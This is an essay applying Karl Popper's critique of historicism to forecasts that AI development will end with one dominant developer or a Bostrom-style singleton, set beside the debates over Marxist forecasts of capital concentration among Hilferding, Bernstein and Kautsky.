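# The Critique of Historicism Applied to Forecasts of AI Consolidation

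## What historicism is, and what it means to forecast AI consolidation

Some writers expect the development of artificial intelligence (AI) to end with a single agent, company or government in charge. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) forecast that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. That agency could be a superintelligent machine or an elected world government. Bostrom called the question open but thought the forecast "more likely true than not".

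If Bostrom had called a single world power inevitable instead of likely, the predicted outcome would be the same, but readers would have different reasons to act. Someone who thinks it likely can ask what would make it less likely, and can work for or against it. Bostrom himself notes that "enlightened resistance" might lower the odds if the costs and risks turn out to exceed the benefits. Someone who thinks it inevitable has no reason to resist, and can only pick a side early or try to make the transition less harmful.

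Such beliefs can also help make themselves true. Jordan (1963) pointed out in *Philosophy and Ideology* that something may happen because people think and act as if it were bound to happen, which sociologists call a self-fulfilling prophecy. If every AI company thinks that only one company can survive, each has a reason to buy up its rivals or shut them out, which makes a single survivor more likely. If only one company did then survive, that would be little evidence that the outcome had been inevitable.

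### Two meanings of one word

The philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) argued for much of his life against claims of historical inevitability, and he called the thinking behind them historicism. In *A Miséria do Historicismo*, the Portuguese translation of *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper (1980) defined it as an approach to the social sciences that treats historical prediction as their main aim, to be achieved by finding the rhythms, patterns, laws or trends beneath the course of history.

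That definition covers only a method. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* adds the belief that history has a necessary direction and an end-point. Marx's theory had both, but Popper also counted early Greek thinkers who saw cities rise and decay in cycles, which have no end-point. A forecaster doesn't have to be a social scientist to be a historicist. Anyone who finds a direction in the past and infers where it must lead is doing what Popper described, whether the subject is class struggle or computing.

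Popper chose the label because he thought it was unfamiliar and hoped to avoid quarrels over what historicism "really" means, but the word already had a long history. The historian Georg Iggers (1995) traced the German *Historismus* back to Friedrich Schlegel's 1797 notes on philology. Schlegel used it to praise Winckelmann, a scholar of ancient art, for recognizing that Antiquity was unlike any other age. A historicist in this older sense holds that we must understand every age in its own terms. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2021) connects this sense with the idea that historians should try to capture what is unique and unrepeatable, and often with relativism, the view that a judgment is true or false only relative to its historical context.

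The older meaning of historicism is nearly the opposite of Popper's. A historian who thinks each age is unique has little reason to expect a law that runs through all of them. The two meanings do overlap, because some of the doctrines Popper called historicist include the claim that social regularities change from one period to the next, so that a feudal economy and an early industrial one have different laws. Someone who believes this can still forecast, but only with laws that govern the passage from each period to the next. Popper denied that such laws exist. Only his sense of the word matters for forecasts about AI.

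### Where the book came from

Popper came to the subject through politics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he became deeply involved in Vienna's left-wing politics as a teenager in 1919 and was briefly a Marxist, until its doctrinaire character put him off. He later recalled that both socialists and National Socialists had claimed to have history on their side. In *Science*, a lecture on his own development, Popper dated his work on the philosophy of science from the autumn of 1919. *The Poverty of Historicism* argues that belief in historical destiny is superstition and that no rational method can predict the course of human history, a thesis he traced to the following winter.

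Popper had an outline of *The Poverty of Historicism* by about 1935. The title plays on Marx's *The Poverty of Philosophy*, which played on a title of Proudhon's. Early in 1936 Popper read a paper under the same title at a friend's house in Brussels. One member of the small audience, Karl Hilferding, later became a victim of the Gestapo. Popper took a teaching post in New Zealand in 1937 and spent the war there, working on this book and a longer one, *The Open Society and Its Enemies*. He called the two his "war effort". A philosophy journal rejected the shorter work, and *Economica* then printed it in three parts in 1944 and 1945.

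The English book followed in 1957. Popper dedicated it to the memory of the countless victims of a belief in "Inexorable Laws of Historical Destiny", which he ascribed to fascists and communists alike. Marcuse (1959) opens his review, *Notes on the Problem of Historical Laws*, by quoting this dedication. In the book's preface, Popper admitted that the original papers had shown only that historicism was a poor and fruitless method. He had since found an argument, starting from the growth of knowledge, that he considered a refutation.

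### Terms for outcomes and terms for predictions

Consolidation is the process by which many independent AI systems, developers or powers merge into one or come under the control of one. A government that folded all its country's AI companies into a single state project would be consolidating them. Consolidation can stop partway, but if it is completed worldwide, the result is what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A world republic that could do both would be a singleton, but the United Nations does not qualify because it can do neither.

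A company that drove every competitor out of the AI market would not be a singleton in Bostrom's sense if governments could still tax it, regulate it or break it up. A singleton also need not be a person, a machine or an office. Bostrom would count a moral code that everyone had adopted and enforced on one another, provided it coordinated behavior across the whole world. A singleton could also contain any number of competing AI companies, as a democratic state does now. Forecasting that one developer will dominate the industry is therefore different from forecasting a singleton, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the other.

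A multipolar world has several independent top-level powers or AI systems, none of them able to control the rest. The present world is multipolar, with the United States and China among its powers. Bostrom thinks a singleton might be perpetually stable once formed. If so, the world would never become multipolar again, and the singleton would be an absorbing state, which is a condition that is never left once entered, as extinction is for a species.

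Some forecasters expect consolidation to come through a runaway lead, in which being ahead in AI helps the leader pull further ahead until rivals can no longer catch up. A company might have such a lead if its AI speeds up the design of its next AI. Others reason from major evolutionary transitions in biology, in which formerly independent units became parts of a new, larger individual, as cells did in the first animals.

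A law is a universal statement that holds wherever its conditions hold. For example, the conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion machines everywhere. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives supply and demand as a social example, which holds in market economies. A trend is a direction of change in one period of history, and it lasts only while its causes last. Growing wealth is a trend that a pandemic could end. A law and a trend can look alike on a graph, since both may produce a smooth line through the data collected so far.

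A conditional prediction has the form "if X happens, Y will follow". One of Popper's examples is that if goods are short, the state controls prices and nobody effectively punishes offenders, a black market will develop. He called an unconditional forecast, such as "capitalism will collapse", a prophecy. Popper accepted that some unconditional forecasts are sound. A doctor who has diagnosed scarlet fever can tell the patient unconditionally to expect a rash, because medicine supplies the conditional prediction (if scarlet fever, then a rash) and the diagnosis supplies the condition. He objected that historicists have no such conditional predictions from which to derive the future of a society.

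### How strong is the forecast?

Take the forecast that one developer will come to control all advanced AI. People can mean at least three things by it:

1. One developer will control all advanced AI, whatever anyone now chooses. This is an inevitability claim.
2. One developer will probably control all advanced AI.
3. One developer will control all advanced AI if it gets two years ahead of its rivals and no government intervenes.

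To call an outcome inevitable is to claim that it would happen whatever people now choose to do. A forecast can be almost certain without meeting that standard. Shops will almost certainly open tomorrow, but that depends entirely on what shopkeepers choose to do. Someone who calls AI consolidation inevitable therefore has to know something about every course events could take, including those that involve an antitrust suit, a treaty, or a discovery nobody has made yet. Popper's critique applies with full force to this claim, because a record of past mergers is only evidence of a trend, which may stop when its causes do, and nobody can know the content of a future discovery in advance.

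The critique has hardly any force against a conditional forecast. Popper wrote in the 1957 preface that his argument is compatible with testing social theories, such as economic ones, by predicting that certain developments will occur under certain conditions. Researchers can test whether a two-year lead produces lasting control by studying older industries in which one firm had a comparable lead, and they may find that the lead usually disappeared. But a forecaster may not drop the condition. An economist who shows that a lead would become permanent without government intervention, and then announces that it will become permanent, has assumed, without saying so, that governments will not intervene.

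A forecast that claims only a probability is harder to classify. It involves no law, and the forecaster concedes that things may go otherwise, so the objection to prophecy does not apply directly. But the forecaster needs a basis for the odds. They may come from conditional predictions combined with estimates of how likely the conditions are, in which case a critic has to dispute the estimates one by one. Or the forecaster may have extrapolated a past trend. The problem with trends then applies again, and saying "70 percent" instead of "certainly" reduces the problem without removing it. Bostrom's forecast is probabilistic, so a critic has to examine his grounds for it. Showing that nobody can prove a singleton inevitable would not refute it.

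### Inevitable, caused, fated

Someone can deny that an outcome is inevitable and still accept that it has causes. Causal determinism is the view that everything that happens has prior causes sufficient to produce it, and that human choices are both effects and causes. Suppose a driver brakes and the car stops short of a child. On the determinist's view, earlier events caused the driver to brake, but the car still stopped because the driver braked, and would otherwise have gone on. Similarly, one developer might come to dominate AI only because certain regulators chose to allow a merger. The dominance would depend on their choice even if earlier events caused that choice.

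Popper believed that prior conditions and the laws of nature leave the future partly open. Readers can doubt historical forecasts without sharing this view, because prior causes could determine the whole future of AI without anyone being able to calculate it beforehand.

Fatalism is the view that our choices make no difference. An inevitability claim is narrower because it covers only one outcome and may leave much else open. Marx thought communism was coming, but he also thought political action could "lessen the birth pangs", so the suffering along the way depended partly on what people did. Similarly, someone convinced that one AI developer must win can care intensely about which one it is and spend a fortune trying to influence the result, which a consistent fatalist would see no reason to do.

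People still move from the narrower view to the wider one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the thoroughgoing historicist to a meteorologist, who can forecast the weather but cannot alter it, and on that view social planning is pointless. Historicists often disliked this conclusion. Popper reported their complaint that other people had used the "inexorable laws" of economics to argue against wage legislation, and that belief in unchanging social laws encourages people to put up quietly with whatever they think is unavoidable. Historicists favored action, and Marx had told philosophers to change the world as well as interpret it. But according to their own theory, action could only speed up or ease a change that was coming anyway.

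## Popper's arguments: unpredictable knowledge, and trends that are not laws

Popper denied that anyone could know which changes were coming in the first place. He had two main reasons. One is that history depends on discoveries that nobody can foresee, and the other is that historicists mistake trends for laws. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* he condensed the argument from discoveries into five steps:

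1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of human history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of our scientific knowledge.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of human history.
4. Therefore there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Therefore the basic aim of historicism is misconceived, and historicism collapses.

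As McDonough (2021) points out in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, only the first two steps are premises. Popper inferred the third from those two, the fourth from the third, and the fifth from the fourth. McDonough illustrates the inference to step 3 with Thomas Malthus, who argued that finite resources and a growing population would soon make mass starvation inevitable. Malthus was wrong because people later learned things about growing food, managing land and limiting births that he could not have known.

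Step 1 is hard to dispute as a statement about the past, but Popper needs it to hold in the future too, and the main evidence for that is that it has held so far. By his own standards that makes it a trend, and trends can stop. Hardly anyone would expect this one to stop, but that expectation doesn't support Popper's claim to have refuted historicism "for strictly logical reasons".

The bigger problem is that step 3 claims more than the premises support. Knowledge can strongly influence history without influencing every part of it. Demographers can roughly predict how many sixty-year-olds a country will have in thirty years, because those people are already thirty. A medical discovery could change the number, though probably not by much. Popper accepted this point in the same preface. *Can we predict the future course of history?* reports that he wrote that his argument rules out predicting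 historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them.

The argument is sound with that restriction, but a critic has to show, case by case, that new knowledge could change the outcome. This is easy to show for AI because the companies compete largely by making discoveries. A forecast about which of them will end up in control is therefore much more likely to be upset by new knowledge than a forecast about sixty-year-olds.

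### Knowing a discovery before it happens

Popper's short defense of step 2 is that, if knowledge grows at all, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". *Can we predict the future course of history?* gives the internet as an example. Anyone in 1957 with a clear idea of the internet and how it would work would already have discovered it, so it would have been part of the knowledge of 1957.

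This shows that nobody can know the content of a discovery in advance. People can still know that a discovery is coming. In 1990, the planners of the Human Genome Project did not know the human DNA sequence, but they expected to have it within about fifteen years, and they had nearly all of it by 2003. *The Grounds for Anti-Historicism* (1995) credits Margaret Gilbert and Fred Berger with a similar defense of social prediction, which depends on the type of future knowledge involved.

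Some forecasts require knowing only that a discovery is coming, but others require knowing something about its content. Suppose someone is confident that researchers will find much better ways of training AI within ten years, and wants to know whether the industry will then have one dominant company or fifty. The new methods will favor the largest developers if they work only in enormous data centers, but will favor everyone else if they let a university train a leading model on a few machines. The forecaster therefore has to know which kind of method researchers will find.

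In Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*, the philosopher David Gordon objects that the short argument is true by definition. Popper uses "future knowledge" to mean things that people will know later but do not know now, so it follows trivially that nobody knows them now. It doesn't follow that there are any such things, or that nobody can predict what people will later accept as knowledge. If someone did predict it, it would no longer count as future knowledge under this definition. Gordon compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they will get some exam questions wrong, because nobody can know the answer to a question whose answer they don't know. The reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions.

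Gordon is right about the logic, but his objection weakens the argument only slightly. He "would not deny" that the past is full of knowledge nobody anticipated, and he would bet that the future will be too. So step 2 still holds as a well-supported claim about how discovery has gone, and a forecaster still has to account for it.

Gordon's other objection is more damaging to Popper's argument. Even if Popper is right that nobody can know all the important developments in future history, someone might still know one of them, and it might be that capitalism is doomed. Gordon mentions an obvious Popperian reply but leaves readers to find and refute it. The reply is presumably that an unforeseen discovery might upset this one prediction too. That possibility alone is a weak objection, since an unforeseen discovery might also upset the forecast about sixty-year-olds. Popper's defender has to describe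 the kind of discovery that would save capitalism and explain why it is likely enough to worry about.

### Can a predictor predict itself?

Popper admitted that the short version was not a logical proof. He said he had a proof elsewhere that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can predict its own future results by scientific methods. He published a first version of the proof in 1950, in a two-part paper on indeterminism in quantum and classical physics, and a longer treatment in *The Open Universe*, which he had written by 1962 but did not publish until 1982.

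Popper was arguing against the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who thought that an intelligence that knew every law of physics and the exact state of the universe could calculate the whole future. McDonough traces step 2 to Popper's belief that the world is unpredictable at every level, more like a cloud than a clock, but the proof doesn't need such a broad claim. The biologist John Maynard Smith, who reviewed *The Open Universe* in the London Review of Books, explained that Popper thought one could hold that every event has a cause and still reject Laplace's conclusion.

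The two are compatible because Laplace's intelligence predicts the world from outside, while every real forecaster is inside it. In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens and Cuypers (2009) call these two kinds of prediction external and embedded predictability. In a fully determined universe, an outside observer could in principle foresee everything, but a person or computer within that universe may still be unable to.

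To see why, imagine a computer that sets out at noon to predict everything it will have worked out by one o'clock:

1. Its results at one o'clock depend on its state at noon, so it needs a complete description of that state.
2. It has to store the description in its own memory, which is part of what it is describing.
3. Its results also depend on what it does between noon and one. During that hour it is busy making the prediction, so it has to predict the steps of its own prediction, including the steps in which it predicts those steps.
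4. All of this takes time. Unless the computer can find a shortcut, it will reach its one o'clock results only by doing the work, and by then it is one o'clock.

According to Rummens and Cuypers, two of the three arguments in the 1950 paper are essentially of this kind. A physical predictor cannot describe its own describing, and it cannot hold enough information about itself. Such arguments assume that the predictor is finite, that it has to finish before the event, and that its prediction has to be complete and exact. The problem is much less serious if the prediction can be partial or approximate. A student can predict that she will pass an exam tomorrow even though she can't predict every sentence she will write in it.

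Popper's remaining argument used a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel, who proved that a consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose we ask a computer whether it will be able to say later whether the information it then holds is consistent. It cannot decide the later question, so Popper suggested that it cannot answer the earlier one either. Rummens and Cuypers reply that a predictor need not attempt the later question. Engineers could build one that gives an error message for any question in pure mathematics, and that message would be perfectly predictable. Rummens and Cuypers find Popper's arguments interesting but not fully convincing, and note that he seems to have thought so too.

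They offer a simpler argument that drops the limits on speed and memory. One system, the predictor, must write down 0 or 1 at a set time to predict which of the two another system will choose later. The second system sees the prediction and always chooses the opposite. A correct prediction P would have to satisfy P = not-P, which has no solution. Neither more computing power nor more knowledge of the second system would help. The result doesn't depend on free will either, because a programmer could write a program that outputs the opposite of whatever it receives.

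The result still has a narrow scope. Suppose the predictor writes 0 whenever it can't find a solution. Then anyone, including the predictor, can work out in advance that the other system will choose 1, but the predictor can't correctly write that answer where the other system will see it. So the paradox limits what forecasters can correctly announce to those whose behavior they are predicting. It doesn't apply to a forecast kept in a sealed envelope. Takács draws a much stronger conclusion from a related paradox, that no omniscient predictor could exist even in an abstract, non-physical sense.

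People who forecast AI consolidation usually publish their forecasts, and some of their readers have the power to prove them wrong. If a government reads that one company is about to control all advanced AI, it may break up the company. The forecast would then be self-defeating, and no amount of computing power would let a forecaster rule this out. But unlike the contrary system in the paradox, real governments don't always do the opposite of what they read. They may ignore the forecast, or act on it too late. The forecaster has to estimate how the government will respond, which is an ordinary question about politics.

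Popper's proof also doesn't fully support the use he made of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he concluded that no society can scientifically predict its own future states of knowledge. If this is true of a society as a whole, including all of its forecasters and computers, then the society will fail to predict something. But the proof doesn't establish what that is, so a forecaster can accept it and still maintain that whatever is unpredictable has no bearing on who will control AI.

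### Why eclipses and not revolutions

Historicists often took astronomy as their model. They reasoned that if astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries ahead, a good enough science of society should have been able to predict the French Revolution. Popper answered this argument in a 1948 lecture on prediction and prophecy.

An astronomer predicts an eclipse by combining laws of motion with the observed positions of the Sun, Earth and Moon. The laws are conditional, so the prediction holds only if those positions are correct and nothing interferes before the eclipse, which may be centuries away. Popper argued that such long-term prophecies are possible only for systems that are "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent". The solar system is isolated because vast empty space separates it from other bodies that could disturb it. It is stationary because the same few bodies keep moving in much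 the same way, and recurrent because they return to similar positions. Popper called such systems very rare in nature, though the life cycles of plants and animals come close if we ignore slow evolutionary change.

A single country is not isolated, since a foreign invasion or an imported disease can upset any forecast about it. Humanity as a whole is better isolated, since events beyond Earth have upset few historical forecasts. But it is much less stationary, because new institutions, weapons and ideas keep appearing and changing the conditions for later events. Popper did see some repetition in history. New religions and new tyrannies arise in somewhat similar ways, and a historian who studies the conditions for past cases may foresee another to a limited extent. But he thought the most striking developments had no precedent.

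Another obstacle is that a forecaster has to know how accurately to measure the present in order to predict the future to a given accuracy. Maynard Smith reports that Popper used a result of the mathematician Jacques Hadamard to show that this can be impossible to know, because in some systems a vanishingly small difference at the start can produce an indefinitely large difference at the end. Meteorologists, for example, cannot predict the weather for a particular day next year even though they know the physics. Nobody has shown that history is equally sensitive throughout, but anyone who compares it to the solar system is assuming that it is not.

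### Laws and trends

Popper's second main argument is that there can be no scientific evidence for a law of history itself, such as a law that societies pass through certain stages. In a passage reprinted in Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism*, he called the development of life, and that of any human society, "a unique historical process". All kinds of causal laws operate in such a process, including those of mechanics, chemistry and heredity, but a description of the process is a single historical statement rather than a law. A scientist could guess a law from one instance, perhaps correctly, but would then have to test it on new instances, and there are none. Someone who had watched only one caterpillar, however carefully, could not foresee from this that it would become a butterfly.

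A statement can have the grammatical form of a law without being one. "Every country that has landed people on the Moon is a republic" covers only a closed list of one country, so we can't infer anything from it about the next country to try. A law must also cover cases nobody has met yet. Nielsen (2015), in *Popper on Strict and Numerical Universality*, regards the contrast between strictly universal laws and statements of individual fact as central to Popper's thought, and tries to clarify it in response to Mogens Blegvad, who had criticized the arguments Popper based on it.

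In Popper's model, explaining an event requires both laws and initial conditions. Suppose a thread breaks when someone hangs a two-pound weight on it. The law is that threads of this structure break under any weight above one pound. The initial conditions are that this thread has that structure and that the weight was two pounds. The law alone doesn't imply that any thread will ever break. Similarly, no set of laws alone implies that wealth will go on growing or that companies will go on merging.

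A trend can be explained in the same way, and it will then last as long as its conditions do. Popper's example is Marx's trend toward an accumulation of means of production, such as factories and machines. Popper pointed out that nobody should expect it to continue in a rapidly shrinking population, and that the population might shrink for reasons outside economics, possibly even because industry had damaged people's health. He said historicists' central mistake was to overlook such conditions and so believe in "absolute trends", which would continue whatever happened. His remedy was to keep trying to imagine conditions under which a favorite trend would disappear. He said historicists were unable to do this and accused them of "a poverty of imagination".

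Several philosophers rejected this part of the critique. Suchting (1972), in *Marx, Popper, and 'historicism'*, distinguished two possible kinds of laws of historical development and rejected Popper's arguments against both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hudelson (1980) argued that Popper had failed to show either that there are no laws of social development or that we could not know them. The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* published two articles on the subject in one 1978 issue, Peter Urbach's *Is Any of Popper's Arguments against Historicism Valid?* and A. Olding's *A Defence of Evolutionary Laws*. In 1993, Alexander Rosenberg returned to scientific innovation as a limit on social prediction.

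One weakness in Popper's argument is its claim that history offers only one instance. The world has had one history, but it has had many states, cities, industries and empires. Someone who proposes that industries with high fixed costs end up with few firms can test this on railways and then on aircraft makers. Popper's objection holds against a law about humanity as a whole but is much weaker against laws about its parts, and a forecaster may be able to combine several of these laws into a prediction about the whole.

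A process can also be predictable when it is the first of its kind. Nobody had set off an atomic bomb before July 1945, but the physicists at Los Alamos had good reason to expect that theirs would explode, because they had tested the relevant laws on neutrons and uranium in the laboratory. The caterpillar's observer could likewise learn a good deal by studying its cells and hormones instead of waiting for a second caterpillar. Such a forecaster relies on a mechanism, an account of how particular causes produce the outcome step by step, in which each step can be tested elsewhere. Popper would not have objected to this in principle. For AI consolidation, however, it is difficult to find steps that researchers have tested as thoroughly as the physicists had tested theirs.

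The line between laws and explained trends is also less sharp than Popper made it look, because many scientific generalizations hold only in normal conditions. *The Grounds for Anti-Historicism* takes an example from the Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen, in which a theory claims that societies tend to develop their productive forces, and then a meteor destroys all human society. Cohen argues that the theory has not failed, because it was about normal conditions. That seems fair, and biologists make the same kind of allowance. But a forecaster could misuse it by calling conditions abnormal whenever a prediction fails. Unlike a meteor, an antitrust suit against the leading AI company is not an outside accident, and a theory of consolidation that sets it aside as abnormal leaves out one of the main things that could prevent consolidation.

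Popper's critique still leaves work for social scientists. He compared social laws to the second law of thermodynamics, which engineers can read as a warning that nobody can build a perfectly efficient machine. He gave "You cannot have a full employment policy without inflation" as a possible social equivalent, calling it promising but unproven. A government can use such a rule without knowing the future course of history. *Can we predict the future course of history?* suggests that Popper's argument may also leave room for cliodynamics, in which Peter Turchin and others build mathematical models of social change and test them against historical data. Like Popper, Turchin distinguishes predictions that test a theory from prophecy.

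### Predicting the end without the steps

A better reply to Popper is that some outcomes can be predicted even though nobody can foresee the discoveries that lead to them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, made the underlying point in the essay *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). Someone watching a chess master play a beginner can predict with great confidence that the master will win, even without being able to predict the master's moves, since anyone who could do that would play about as well as the master.

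This is a counterexample to the form of Popper's argument. The moves strongly influence the course of the game (step 1), and the spectator cannot predict them (step 2). If step 3 followed, the spectator could not predict the result, but anyone can predict it. A forecaster might similarly argue that although nobody knows which discoveries the most capable AI developer or machine will make, it will make better ones than its rivals and so will win.

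Three things make the chess prediction safe. The rules are fixed, so the beginner can't add pieces or get help. The goal is fixed too, because both players want checkmate throughout the game. And the gap in skill is known from earlier games, which determine the players' ratings. In the standard formula, a player rated D points higher has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)), counting a win as one and a draw as half. A lead of 400 points gives about 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives about 0.99. The formula is reliable because players have tested it in a great many games under the same rules.

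Short, narrow contests in history can come close to this. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British-led army with machine guns and modern artillery faced a larger force armed mostly with spears, swords and older rifles. An informed observer could have named the winner that morning without predicting a single maneuver. But a forecast that the more powerful side would still be ruling Sudan in 1960 would have failed, because Sudan became independent in 1956. By then Britain had fought two world wars, colonial rule had lost much of its legitimacy, and the British government had different aims, so the advantage Britain held in 1898 no longer decided who ruled Sudan.

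The longer a forecast runs, the less likely all three conditions are to hold. In a contest over AI, governments can change the rules and losing companies can join forces. The leader may also want profit more than dominance and be content to share the market. Benchmark scores measure the gap only on the benchmark's tasks, and nobody has a record of many earlier contests for control of the world with which to convert those scores into odds. The chess reply works best for a short contest between an AI system and people who can't change the rules. A forecaster who relies on it has to show, among other things, that the real contest would be like that.

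An end can also be predicted without its steps, and without a master player, when nearly every path leads to it. A drop of ink in a still glass of water will spread until the color is even, whatever path each particle takes. Ink in water is neither stationary nor recurrent, so Popper's list of conditions for long-term prediction was too strict. History could work the same way if it had an absorbing state, a state that cannot be left. Suppose the world has a one percent chance each year of falling under a single power, and no chance of getting out. We can then calculate the probability that this happens within n years without foreseeing any particular discovery or war. It is 1 − 0.99^n, which is about 63 percent after a century and over 99 percent after five centuries.

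The calculation requires that the yearly chance not shrink too fast. If it starts at one percent and halves every century, perhaps because countries get better at preventing domination, the total probability never rises above about 87 percent, however long the world lasts. If the single power can also fall apart, the state isn't absorbing and the argument fails. New knowledge could affect either assumption, for example by changing how well weak states can defend themselves or how well a world government can watch its subjects. Popper's point about discoveries therefore still applies in a more limited form. A forecaster doesn't have to know which discoveries will be made, but does have to explain why none of them would change the odds enough to matter.

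### Four questions to ask of a forecast

Popper's arguments and the replies to them suggest four questions for anyone who predicts the course of history. Malthus's forecast of mass starvation shows how these questions apply.

1. **Does the forecast rest on a law, a trend or a mechanism?** Malthus had a mechanism, since he explained why a growing population would press against a limited supply of food. That gave his critics something to examine. A forecaster who has only a line on a graph has given no reason for the line to continue.

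2. **Which conditions must persist?** For Malthus, farms had to go on yielding little more per acre than before, and people had to go on having large families. The forecaster should list such conditions beforehand, including the ones so familiar that nobody thinks of them as conditions. Those who expect one AI developer to win often take it for granted that governments will stand by.

3. **What kind of discovery would break it?** Nobody in Malthus's day could have described artificial fertilizer or the contraceptive pill. But a critic could have said that the forecast would fail if people found a way to grow much more food on the same land, or an easy way to have fewer children. It takes no knowledge of a future discovery to say what it would have to do.

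4. **What observation, by when, would count against it?** Popper insisted that scientists settle in advance which observations would refute a theory. The philosopher Imre Lakatos replied that they rarely give up a theory so easily, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. If astronomers had failed to find Neptune where Newton's theory implied it should be, they could have blamed the atmosphere or an asteroid belt and kept the theory. Forecasters have the same excuses available, and a further one if they set no date, because they can always say that the event is still to come. A prediction that starvation will come "soon" can survive for centuries. A prediction that one company will own most of the world's AI computing power by 2035 can fail in 2035.

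## Marxist inevitability and the conduct of socialist parties

Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels forecast the end of capitalism without setting a date. In *The Communist Manifesto* (1848), they wrote that industry had already concentrated property in a few hands. They observed that shopkeepers, craftsmen and peasants were sinking into the proletariat, the class that lives by wages, because they had too little capital to compete with large firms. They also wrote that economic crises kept returning, each more threatening than the last. They concluded that the fall of the bourgeoisie, the class that owns industry, and the victory of the proletariat were "equally inevitable".

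Marx, in *Capital Volume One* (1867), repeated that line in a footnote to a short chapter on how the change would come about. He expected it to go like this:

1. Large firms beat small ones, so the number of capitalists keeps falling. "One capitalist always kills many," he wrote.
2. Workers become more numerous and more miserable, and working together in large factories teaches them discipline and organization.
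3. Monopoly starts to hold production back.
4. The workers take over the firms. Marx thought this would be much quicker and less violent than the rise of capitalism, because the mass of the people would only have to dispossess a few owners.

Marx wrote that capitalism would bring about its own end "with the inexorability of a law of Nature". The first step in his argument is a forecast of consolidation, and the other steps depend on it. If small firms survive, there is no tiny group of owners to dispossess, and many people keep a stake in private property. The economist Ludwig von Mises, a critic, argued in *Socialism* that Marx had rested the inevitability of socialism on the concentration of capital. Marx's followers gave concentration the same importance. According to *Testing Marx* (Bartels, Kersting and Wolf, 2023), Karl Kautsky, the leading theorist of the German Social Democratic Party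 (SPD), expected one person or one company to end up owning all capital.

### Hilferding's general cartel

In *Finance Capital* (1910), Rudolf Hilferding, a socialist economist who later served twice as Germany's finance minister, described how this might happen without anyone planning it. He started from the cartel, a group of firms that agree on prices instead of competing. If the owners of iron-ore mines form a cartel and raise their prices, the ironmakers who buy ore earn less. The ironmakers can buy mines, or they can form their own cartel, which lets them bargain with the mines and charge their customers more. Either way, fewer independent firms are left, and whoever buys the iron now has the same problem. Where an industry is too scattered to organize, its profits shrink until the owners are in effect employees of the cartels.

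Hilferding saw no absolute limit to this process. Its final outcome would be a "general cartel", a single body that decided how much every industry produced and who received the product, so that money no longer had any use.

Later in the same book, however, Hilferding described at least two things that could stop the trend he had identified. He wrote that a general cartel was economically conceivable but socially and politically impossible, because the conflict of interests it created would destroy it. He also explained that a cartel's high prices attract outsiders, who then undercut it. The American steel trust had cut production in 1907 and 1908 to keep prices up, and a year later the market collapsed anyway.

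Competition and the courts both stopped consolidation in the United States. U.S. Steel made about two-thirds of American steel when it began in 1901 but only about a third by the 1950s, because its rivals grew faster. The Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil in 1911, a year after Hilferding's *Finance Capital* came out.

### Bernstein counts the firms

Eduard Bernstein had helped Kautsky draft the SPD's 1891 program, known as the Erfurt Programme. By the late 1890s he doubted much of its theory and turned to official statistics to test it. Bernstein, in *Evolutionary Socialism* (1899), compared the German business censuses of 1882 and 1895. Kautsky, in *La doctrina socialista*, the Spanish translation of his reply, used the same two censuses to defend Marx. Their figures can be combined:

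| People in the business | Employed in 1882 (millions) | Employed in 1895 (millions) | Change | Share of workforce, 1882 | Share of workforce, 1895 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.88 | 1.71 | −9% | 26% | 17% |
| 2–5 | 2.46 | 3.06 | +24% | 33% | 30% |
| 6–10 | 0.50 | 0.83 | +67% | 7% | 8% |
| 11–50 | 0.89 | 1.62 | +82% | 12% | 16% |
| Over 50 | 1.61 | 3.04 | +89% | 22% | 30% |
| All | 7.34 | 10.27 | +40% | 100% | 100% |

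Bernstein's figures for small businesses left out people who worked alone, a group that was shrinking. Employment in the other small businesses had grown by 24 percent, while the population had grown by only 13.5 percent. He concluded that large industry was mostly growing alongside smaller firms, not absorbing them. Bread factories made good profits, for example, but master bakers survived because customers wanted a shop nearby. The number of master bakers had risen from 74,283 to 77,609. Large industry also created work for small firms by making their materials cheaper.

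Kautsky compared small businesses with the whole workforce, which had grown by 40 percent. Including people who worked alone, he found that the share of workers in businesses of up to five people had fallen from 59 to 46.5 percent. The growth in the number of small businesses came from shops, inns and boarding houses. Without those, the number had fallen by more than 170,000. Many of the owners were independent only in name, such as innkeepers who got their beer and furniture on credit from a brewery. Kautsky also quoted an 1896 article in which Bernstein himself had estimated that large factories' share of industrial output had risen from about half to at least 60 or 70 percent.

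Both men had their figures right but disagreed about what Marx had forecast. Marx was right if he meant that large firms would employ a growing share of workers, but wrong if he meant that small firms would disappear. The shift toward large firms continued. According to German History in Documents and Images' *Concentration of Enterprise (1882–1907)*, businesses of up to five people employed 59.8 percent of workers in industry and trades in 1882, 41.8 percent in 1895 and 31.2 percent in 1907. But a share can fall for a very long time without reaching zero, and German firms with fewer than 250 people still employ more than half of the country's business workforce. The argument for revolution depended on small firms disappearing, or at least ceasing to matter politically.

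Farming was worse for the theory. Medium-sized peasant farms had gained more ground since 1882 than large estates had.

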